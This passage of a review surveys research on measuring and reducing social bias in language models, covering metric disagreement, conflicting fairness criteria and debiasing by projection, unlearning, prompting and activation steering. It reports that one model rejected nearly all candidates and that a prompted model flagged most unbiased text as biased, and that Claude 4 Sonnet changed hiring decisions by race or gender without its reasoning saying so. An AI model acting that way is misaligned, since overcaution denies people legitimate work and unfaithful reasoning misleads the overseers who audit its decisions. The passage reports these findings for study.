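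For each system, they compared the vectors' association score with the gaps between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Across hundreds of trained models, the score and the gaps had no correlation or a negative one in most conditions, and a moderately high correlation in a handful.

Cao and colleagues extended the comparison to 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They measured how much each score varied between groups, such as religions, and checked whether models with larger differences on an intrinsic test also had larger differences on a task. Few of the correlations for toxicity and sentiment were significantly positive, and none of the five for stereotypes was. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* also compared intrinsic measures with one another and found many of them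 incompatible, so they can't all be good predictors of how a model behaves.

Bias measurements may disagree because a model's internal biases have little to do with its behaviour, or because the tests measure different biases. For example, there is no obvious reason why a score for linking women with family and men with careers would predict errors on abusive tweets about women. If the tests disagree because they measure different biases, testing for the same bias in both should raise the correlation between their scores.

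Intrinsic and extrinsic bias measurements sometimes agree more closely when the intrinsic test uses words suited to the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated an earlier comparison of word-vector bias measurements with word lists taken from the task data. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed low or absent for hate speech. Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one intrinsic test with non-toxic and toxic ones. For gender, the test's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but many of the other correlations remained insignificant.

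They also restricted a comparison about race to the groups that both tests covered, which raised the correlation from −0.08 to 0.19. That is very weak evidence, because they could run the text-generation test on only 12 of the models, so the 95% confidence interval for 0.19 runs from about −0.43 to 0.69.

Matching can also produce agreement that doesn't extend to other data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an earlier study that had found a strong correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias when measuring both on the same dataset. When the researchers measured intrinsic bias on WinoBias instead, the correlation disappeared ($r^2=0.025$). The near-perfect correlations that Sivakumar and colleagues found using one score and one set of sentences may have the same limitation.

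Mismatched tests therefore explain much of the disagreement for pronouns, but the hate-speech results remain unexplained. Even when an intrinsic score correlates well with bias on a task, it can't replace testing the task itself. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, the pronoun system still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1 score when its word vectors had an association score of zero.

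### Standard tests and everyday writing

Lum and colleagues asked whether a standard test predicts bias in the kind of text people request from an assistant. The test gives a model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male and female next words. They used 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. For the realistic tests, they had models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and short passages for people learning English, all about workers in the same occupations.

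They calculated the same three metrics each time. For occupation $o$, let $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ be the male and female shares, and $p_o^s$ and $p_o^a$ the shares that follow and contradict the stereotype. Averaged over $O$ occupations, the metrics are

$$\text{neutrality}=\frac1O\sum_o|p_o^m-p_o^f|,\quad \text{skew}=\frac1O\sum_o(p_o^m-p_o^f),\quad \text{stereotype}=\frac1O\sum_o(p_o^s-p_o^a).$$

Two invented models show how far these can diverge:

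| | Female nurses | Female carpenters | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Model A has no skew but is strongly stereotyped. Model B never writes about men, yet its stereotype score is perfect.

The real models were three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. GPT-4 and Mixtral took only the realistic tests, because their providers did not supply next-word probabilities. The rank correlations between the standard test and each realistic one were:

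| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

None is statistically significant. On all three metrics, the standard test rated the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 the least biased of the three sizes. The realistic tests agreed in three of nine cases, the number expected from choosing at random. When Lum and colleagues compared all seven models, the standard and realistic tests never rated the same model least biased, although about one match would be expected by chance.

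The study is too small to rule out a useful relationship, since a rank correlation across seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be significant. The researchers also treated the most negative skew as the least biased, so by that metric they would have chosen Model B. "Accountant is" is an unnatural opening for "he" or "she", which may make this a worse test than most. Still, anyone choosing a model with a standard test needs evidence that the test works, and this study found none. The realistic tests hardly predicted each other either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a parent and a language teacher might need different models.

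### Ten tests on the same ten models

Guey and colleagues compared ten tests that use only a model's answers, leaving out intrinsic tests. They rebuilt each test to measure gender bias about occupations and submitted all 268 items three times to each of ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tests ranged from multiple-choice questions to reference letters and a forced choice between two equally qualified candidates.

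Eight tests detected bias, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, found almost none because the models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". The BBQ scores that providers advertise today therefore barely distinguish one leading model from another.

The eight tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Kendall's $W$ measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. The tests' rankings had a $W$ of 0.07, below the average of about 0.12 for eight random rankings. The researchers also ran most of the tests for social class bias and found no significant agreement ($W=0.10$). Agreement on age bias was significant ($W=0.32$) until they excluded tests on which nearly all models had answered neutrally.

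Much of this disagreement is probably noise. To estimate a test's reliability, the researchers split its items in half and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. If two tests have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the correlation one can expect to observe between them is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

The two most reliable tests, on pronouns and hiring, had reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.56. Even if they measured exactly the same bias, their results would correlate at only about 0.56. Under the same assumption, the persona test (0.39) and the opinion survey (0.04) would correlate at 0.12. Guey and colleagues estimate that ranking such similar models reliably would take about 38 hiring items instead of 12, and about 248 persona items instead of 40.

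The researchers argue that noise isn't the main cause, because some tests became more reliable when they added six weaker models, but the rankings still disagreed. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because although the persona test's reliability rose to 0.71, two others reached only 0.22 and 0.13, and two more still gave no usable signal. The researchers did not run the pronoun and hiring tests on the weaker models.

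The direction of the bias is better evidence that the tests measure different things. In this table, positive scores favour men or follow the stereotype, and negative scores favour women:

| Model | Written personas | Pronouns | Forced hiring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
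| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.65 | 0.00 | refused |
| Average of all ten (nine for hiring) | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.37 |

On average, the models followed stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun, but favoured women when they had to choose whom to hire. For social class, they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 forced decisions, but their personas leaned slightly towards the stereotype. These results fit the earlier evidence that post-training overcorrects some decisions and leaves other associations in place.

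The rankings also depend on whether "most biased" takes the direction of the bias into account. Across the nine models tested on both pronouns and hiring, the published scores correlate at 0.54 with their plus and minus signs and at −0.59 without them. The models that lean most towards men on pronouns tend to lean least towards women in hiring. With nine models, neither correlation is statistically significant, but the change from positive to negative comes from a scoring decision that a buyer may never see.

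### Whether an association predicts a decision

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models' associations between Chilean surnames and social class affect their decisions. The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones, with the rare ones included to check whether models were reacting to unusual names. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts.

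To measure association, the study had each model divide 100 points among the kinds of university or school that a person with a given surname might have attended. To measure decisions, it had the models score invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each of the 192 main profiles appeared with an elite surname, with a common one and with no name, and the evidence stayed the same. The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames:

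| Model | Association (points) | Decision (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −0.034 |

For five of the models, the results ruled out an average effect on decisions larger than 0.1 standard deviations. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect that large. Llama 4 Maverick slightly favoured elite names.

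Across the eight models, association and decision effects correlated at 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. This estimate is almost uninformative, and hardly any model showed an effect on decisions that associations could have predicted. The results for Gemini and Claude are more informative because both models strongly linked elite surnames with elite schools but didn't give candidates with elite surnames higher scores.

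However, the decision task gave stereotypes little chance to affect the outcome. Every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main prompts stated how to weigh them. A smaller test that omitted the weights but kept the evidence also found no reliable advantage for elite names. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found that associations predicted GPT-4's decisions when it had no information about qualifications. Both findings make sense if associations matter mainly when there is little relevant evidence, as the pronoun experiments suggest.

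### What a model's answers can and cannot show

Most deployers can test only a model's outputs. Comparing its outputs for paired CVs can establish that it treats people differently, even without evidence about its internal workings. But finding no difference does not show that the model would treat people equally given another prompt or cue.

Abstentions make neutral results especially hard to interpret. Some BBQ questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown". If a model gives that answer to a share $a$ of these questions, and $b$ of its $n$ other answers follow the stereotype, its score is

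$$s=(1-a)\left(\frac{2b}{n}-1\right).$$

On 100 such questions, one model might abstain on 90 and follow the stereotype in nine of the other ten, which gives $0.1\times0.8=0.08$. Another might abstain on 50 and follow the stereotype in 29 of the other 50, which gives $0.5\times0.16=0.08$. The scores are equal even though the first model rarely guesses but nearly always follows the stereotype when it does, and the second guesses often but favors the stereotype only slightly.

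*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) compared 30 models on BBQ and on UnQover, which has no "unknown" option. GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ but leaned towards women when it had to choose. Instruction tuning made the small Llama 3.2 3B abstain more often, but also raised its BBQ bias score from 11.95 to 15.71 on a scale that runs to 100. The added abstentions replaced more answers that contradicted stereotypes than answers that followed them.

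Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning suppresses stereotypes without removing them, partly on the evidence that internal representations barely changed. But their similarity measure covers everything a model represents about the prompts, so it can't show that the stereotypes in particular survived. The causal tracing by Yahia and colleagues is more direct evidence that they did. A forced choice also may not reveal how a model behaves in use. If a hiring system would decline to choose between two candidates by name alone, the choice a test forces it to make may never affect anyone. Guey and colleagues sensibly suggest reporting refusals as a separate outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates by gender or age but usually chose by social class.

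### Whether written reasoning reveals a bias

*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias in the reasoning that models write out before answering matches bias in their answers. It used BBQ and five small models of up to about 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased, and an answer counted as biased if it differed from BBQ's correct answer. Biased reasoning and biased answers mostly went together, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias.

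That figure probably understates the connection. The study counted wrong answers as biased even when they contradicted the stereotype or were a needless "unknown". Also, the correlation between two yes-or-no labels cannot reach 1 when one label is more common than the other. If 10% of the reasoning and 30% of the answers are biased, and biased reasoning always leads to a biased answer, the correlation is only 0.51.

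When Rajwal and colleagues put biased reasoning into the prompt, the models gave more biased answers, and unbiased reasoning generally made the answers less biased. A deployer who finds a stereotype in a model's reasoning therefore has good reason to investigate. But a model can give a biased answer after reasoning that looks fair, so reading the reasoning can't replace comparing outcomes. The study did not test larger models trained specifically to reason at length.

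### Fairness criteria that conflict

Even a perfectly reliable test would not settle which differences are unfair. For example, a hiring tool might assess 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 suitable applicants in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, it selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones.

| | Selected | Suitable among those selected |
|---|---|---|
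| Group A | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Group B | 32 | 16 (50%) |

The tool meets the equalised odds criterion because its error rates are the same for both groups. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, and its precision differs between the groups. Changing it to satisfy one of those criteria would generally violate another. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, found that differences between task-based fairness metrics can also have systematic explanations, so two metrics can disagree without either being faulty.

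In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for a general-purpose model. A bank may want to exclude gender from lending decisions, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant. Removing the information for the bank would make the model worse for the doctor. Hiding it from the model is also impractical, because models can infer personal characteristics from ordinary writing. In February 2024, Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of people in its images even when users asked for historical scenes in which nearly everyone had been a white man. The same variety might have been welcome in pictures of present-day doctors.

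A system built from fair components can still be unfair. A company might use one model to summarise CVs and another to rank the summaries, and each could pass its own bias test while the combination favoured one group.

Anthis and colleagues use "impossibility" to mean that no general-purpose model can satisfy strict fairness criteria in every context. They acknowledge that they have not proved this mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the problem. One model could still be fairer than another in most of its uses. They also recommend testing models in particular contexts, where many of the difficulties become manageable. An employer that uses a model to screen applicants knows roughly who applies, what information the model receives and what happens to the people it rejects, so the employer can measure selection rates and error rates on that task. The employer still has to decide,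 within the law, which of these rates should be equal across groups.

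## What reduces bias and at which stage

An employer whose hiring tool fails a test with paired CVs can try to fix it at several points, from the choice of model to the wording of a prompt. Only the model's developer can change the pretraining corpus. Anyone who can download the weights can edit or fine-tune the model, and everyone else can change only its inputs and outputs.

### Changing the pretraining

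Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers rely too much on repairing finished models, a habit they call "fix it in post" after the film industry's phrase for leaving problems to post-production. One of their examples is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the model's associations. Biderman and colleagues would rather have developers watch for a bias during training and rebalance the data before the model learns it.

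The timing supports this idea, since Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores rise mostly in early pretraining. But it is hard to know what to change, because filtering the text had unpredictable effects. For example, the StereoSet score for religion rose whichever source they left out of the Dolma corpus.

Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no training method that would make the share of women an image generator shows in each profession match US labour statistics. Matching the training images to those statistics isn't enough. The case for acting early is therefore mainly a case for more research, and they accept that quick repairs are often necessary in the meantime.

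### Subtracting a bias from the representations

Anyone with the weights can try projection debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced for word vectors. It estimates a direction $u$ that stands for gender, from the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he", and removes each vector's component along it:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u)\,u.$$

Here $u$ has length 1. If $v=(3,4)$ and $u=(1,0)$, then $v\cdot u=3$, and subtracting $3u$ from $v$ leaves $(0,4)$. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to words like "nurse" but not to words like "mother", whose meaning includes gender. Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

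Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, object that this mostly hides the bias, because words that shared a stereotype remain close to one another. Four invented vectors show how that can happen:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Receptionist | (2, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Captain | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Carpenter | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) |

The first number no longer separates the two jobs stereotyped as female from the two stereotyped as male, but the second still does. A classifier that learned to reject "nurse" could also reject "receptionist".

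Gonen and Goldberg tested this on the debiased vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, and used a program to sort them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before debiasing.

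These figures include words such as "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose connection with women is hardly a stereotype, so the results for professions are more informative. The more strongly a profession was associated with men before debiasing, the more male-leaning words it still had among its nearest neighbours afterwards, with a correlation of 0.61, down from 0.75.

Later methods partly address the objection. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes methods that aim to remove everything a linear classifier could use to recover gender. One repeatedly finds a direction that reveals gender and subtracts it. Another, LEACE, gives the two groups the same average representation. In the four-word example, a second subtraction would remove the second number too, leaving nothing. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so they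 lose much less. But the guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and Gonen and Goldberg used a non-linear one.

Fine-tuning can also undo the work. When Steed and colleagues debiased RoBERTa's representations and then trained it on biographies, the classifier's biases hardly changed.

### Debiasing a model before others fine-tune it

A provider could instead debias a model while training it on one task, then release it for others to fine-tune. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this with RoBERTa. In one version, they first trained it to detect hate speech with the loss

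$$\ell+\alpha\sum_w \phi(w,x)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $w$ is a group name such as "Muslim" in the text $x$, and $\phi$ is how much the prediction changes when that word is deleted. The second term penalises the model for relying on the name itself, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the model on a different dataset with no debiasing.

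The datasets came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and each was used in the first stage with the other in the second. In this table, bias is calculated by taking the gap between the false positive rate for sentences that name a group and the overall false positive rate, then adding up the gaps for all groups. F1 measures how well the classifier detects hate speech.

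| Training | Gab: bias | Gab: F1 | Stormfront: bias | Stormfront: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 49.6 | 11.5 | 53.7 |
| First stage without debiasing | 14.0 | 47.8 | 8.3 | 55.8 |
| First stage with debiasing | 12.2 | 49.9 | 6.9 | 56.4 |
| Debiasing on the final task | 4.2 | 43.4 | 3.8 | 51.5 |

Bias fell in both cases, but most of the drop also occurred without debiasing in the first stage. Extra training on hate speech detection seems to have helped more than the debiasing did. Debiasing on the final task reduced bias much further but lowered F1. Jin and colleagues say their method does not rival debiasing on the final task.

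The method worked better on dialect bias. A filter for abusive posts correctly passed 78.8% of tweets in African American English after ordinary training and 81.2% when the first stage of training was debiased. Debiasing on the final task lowered the figure to 77.5% or less.

On the pronoun task, debiasing the model in the first stage left it more biased than skipping that stage entirely. Treating several biases at once was also unreliable, and one model meant to reduce three biases failed on the pronoun task in five of six runs. Freezing the debiased weights to protect them increased bias in two of the three transfers tested.

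### Unlearning stereotypes before a decision

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, asked whether removing gender stereotypes from newer models makes their later decisions fairer. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini. The training questions had "women" and "men" as possible answers, as in "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" The method minimises

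$$L=-\lambda_1L_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{learn}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{gap}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{norm}}.$$

The first term makes the stereotyped answer less likely and the second makes the other answer more likely. The third penalises any difference between the two answers' probabilities, and the fourth keeps the model close to the original on neutral prompts. The $\lambda$ values are weights.

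The third term was essential. Without it, the probability Gemma gave the stereotyped answer fell from 0.81 to almost zero, and Phi's result was similar. Both models now had the opposite bias, but a developer who checked only whether the stereotype was gone would have called this a success.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on three standard tabular datasets of personal data, rewritten as text. The tasks were to predict whether someone has a job (ACS Employment), earns over $50,000 (Adult) or is a good credit risk (German Credit). The table shows the gap between the probabilities of the two answers before and after unlearning, then each task's equalised odds gap, the difference in error rates between women and men.

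| Model | Stereotype gap | ACS Employment | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Eight of the nine task gaps shrank, and so did eight of the nine gaps in the rate of positive predictions. Arzaghi and colleagues report both results as statistically significant (p = 0.019). The improvement in accuracy gaps was not significant (p = 0.089). Their test counts how many gaps shrank, not by how much, so Llama's large deterioration on German Credit counts no more than its slight improvement on ACS Employment. The nine results also share three models and three datasets, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be.

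Unlearning removed 85% of Gemma's stereotype gap but only 11% of its error gap on the Adult dataset. This is consistent with Steed and colleagues' finding that, for biographies, the task data had much more influence than the pretrained model. Unlearning can help a little on such tasks, but a provider can't use it to make a deployer's classifier fair.

### Curating the task data

A deployer who trains a model can also change the training examples. Steed and colleagues found that balancing the numbers of men and women did little to reduce bias, and Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, got the same result with BERT on the same biographies. Baksi and colleagues then searched BERT's vocabulary for words close to "he" or "she", checked them by hand, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. The classifier's bias fell for every occupation.

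Deleting words did not work as well for toxic comments. Removing every mention of terms such as "gay" reduced bias only when BERT had not been pretrained, much as Steed and colleagues found with RoBERTa. This result undercuts the title of Baksi and colleagues' paper.

Another option is to add a copy of each record with the gender swapped, so that gender no longer predicts the outcome. Arzaghi and colleagues tried this with a simple classifier trained on Llama's representations of the ACS records. The gap between women and men in the rate of positive predictions fell from 0.084 to 0.080 with swapped copies, 0.071 with unlearning and 0.014 with both. The pattern was much the same for Gemma and Phi, which is the best evidence in the study for treating the model and the data together.

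On German Credit, however, the swapped copies cut the accuracy of the Llama-based classifier from 80.3% to 70.5%. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so a bank could be right nearly as often without the classifier by approving everyone, which would also close the gap between women and men.

### Asking the model to be fair

Prompting doesn't require access to the weights, so it is the easiest remedy to try. Sivakumar and colleagues tested several prompts on the pronoun task. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy measured on sentences with a clear answer.

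| Prompt | Average bias | Accuracy | Correlation with original biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% | 94.9% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 94.2% | 0.96 |
| Explain stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% | 94.0% | 0.97 |
| Answer, then revise | 29.6% | 93.6% | 0.97 |
| Use neutral placeholders first | 5.7% | 90.3% | 0.69 |
| State that *all* workers defy the stereotype | 18.1% | 87.9% | −0.62 |
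| State that *most* workers defy the stereotype | 9.3% | 96.0% | −0.47 |

Plain instructions and self-correction made little difference. The most effective prompt replaced the revealing terms with neutral placeholders, then repeated the question with the original terms, but it lowered accuracy by more than four points. The last two prompts included claims such as "all flutists are men". The "all" version worked partly by creating the opposite bias. Accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype fell from 98.4% to 80.5%, well below the 95.4% for sentences that contradicted it.

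None of the prompts worked consistently across models. With placeholders, the biases still correlated with the original ones at 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. But the placeholders changed the pattern of bias less in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B version, even though the 70B version did much better on their reasoning test.

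Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, reached a more favourable verdict on prompts. They compared four prompting methods with four training methods on seven models, using ambiguous questions from BBQ. One describes an office shared by a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them is productive. The score is the share of answers that avoid the stereotype:

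$$\text{score}=\frac{N_{\text{anti}}+N_{\text{unknown}}}{N_{\text{stereo}}+N_{\text{anti}}+N_{\text{unknown}}}.$$

These are the scores for three of the models, in per cent:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.2 | 46.9 |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 52.6 | 91.6 | 56.5 |
| Prompt: revise the first answer | 82.7 | 90.8 | 79.2 |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 95.5 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
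| Prompt: reason step by step | 82.8 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Training on anti-stereotyped examples | 52.1 | 81.2 | – |
| Preference training (DPO) | 58.6 | 85.9 | – |
| Subtracting a "bias vector" | 82.8 | 90.0 | – |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | 47.3 | – |

The researchers subtracted a bias vector by training a deliberately biased copy of the model and moving the original's weights the opposite way. This improved the score more than the other training methods did, but it badly damaged the models. Llama's accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per question, fell from 94% to 60%. Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model both helpful and harmless, often lowered the score. The models answered "unknown" less often, so Xu and colleagues suspect that rewarding helpfulness made them more decisive.

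The score depends heavily on such abstentions. Each question offered two people and asked for one answer, so a model that guessed at random would score 50%. Six of the seven models started within six points of that, and a model can't score much higher unless it declines to choose or favours the anti-stereotyped person. Declining is the right response to these questions, but the test included no questions with a clear answer, so it would not expose a model that declined too often. The comparison also favours prompting, because the first three training methods in the table used sentences from StereoSet, which poses a quite different task.

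Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also found evidence that prompts can make a model overcautious. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, they report that Llama 2 7B Chat was good at spotting bias in BBQ but labelled over 90% of unbiased content as biased. They call the apparent success of such prompts "false prosperity".

Asking the model to revise its answer raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 30 points in one study but slightly increased Llama 3 8B's bias in the other. Both prompts drew on the same earlier paper, and the models are closely related, but the studies used different tasks and scores. A deployer therefore can't assume that a prompt that did well on a benchmark will work in its product.

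### Editing the model as it runs

Real hiring prompts contain much more than a CV and a name. Karvonen and Marks first tested short prompts that included one of four instructions against bias, and found almost no difference between Black and White or male and female candidates. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

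Asking the three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This test used an older version of Claude because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal state (its activations) while it processes a prompt. They ran four open models on invented examples about people of different races and genders and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction $u$, scaled to length 1. At every layer and word, they replaced the activation $v$ with

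$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Projection debiasing is the case $b=0$. If the groups average 1 and 3 along $u=(1,0)$, the midpoint is 2, so $(3,4)$ becomes $(2,4)$ and not $(0,4)$. The choice of midpoint matters because zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. Setting the component to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

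Steering cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. Steering lowered scores on the MMLU exam by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 points (Gemma 3 12B).

Gonen and Goldberg's objection still applies in principle, since other directions may carry information about race or gender. But Karvonen and Marks measured the model's decisions, which became nearly equal across race and gender. The edit may work better here than in the biography experiment because the model isn't trained afterward and so can't relearn the bias from task data. The tests covered only two races and two genders and mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so an employer should check that the result holds for its own prompts.

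### When groups should be treated differently

A method that teaches a model to ignore groups will cause mistakes where differences between groups matter. For example, US conscription law applies to men but not women. An employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat the absence of any difference between groups as ideal.

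They wrote 16,000 questions to test for the opposite failure. Half have an answer that distinguishes between two groups, and for the rest the right answer is to treat them alike. On the first half, the difference awareness score is

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C},$$

where $A$ counts correct answers, $B$ counts answers that pick the wrong group, and $C$ counts answers that treat the groups as equal. A model that always chose the neutral option would score zero here, though it would get a perfect score on the ambiguous BBQ questions that Xu and colleagues used. A second measure checks that a model distinguishes between groups only when it should.

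Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing debiasing methods may backfire: telling a model to avoid prejudice can make it more likely to deny a real difference. Some of their questions rest on contested values, such as whether an insult does more harm to a stereotyped group, but the legal and factual questions are harder to dismiss. They advise users to choose the parts of the test that suit their purpose. An employer may want a model to ignore religion when it ranks applicants but not when it drafts advice on religious dress, so using a single setting for both tasks would be a mistake.

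### What a deployer can do without the weights

A company that uses a model through a paid API can't edit its activations or make it unlearn stereotypes, but the company does control the prompt, the information it sends and the decision it asks for. It should test these together, with the company description and selection rules it will use in practice. The short prompts that Karvonen and Marks started with would have passed most audits, even though bias appeared once they added this kind of detail.

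Removing names and pronouns from CVs is easy and takes away the most obvious cues, but it leaves colleges and dialect, so the company should run paired tests on those too. The company can also give the model more job-related evidence and explicit criteria, since models rely more on stereotypes when the input is ambiguous. Scoring applicants one at a time may also help, because side-by-side comparison widened most of the dialect gaps that Kondapally and colleagues measured.

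Debiasing prompts are worth trying as long as the company also measures accuracy and checks whether the bias has reversed. Step-by-step reasoning did well in *BiasFreeBench*, but a model's reasoning is not evidence that its decision was fair. If a gap remains, the company can switch to an open model that it runs itself, which would make steering possible. It can also give the model a narrower task, such as extracting qualifications from CVs, and leave the ranking to people or fixed rules. It would still need to test the extraction, because a model that overlooks some applicants' qualifications can put them at a disadvantage before the ranking.
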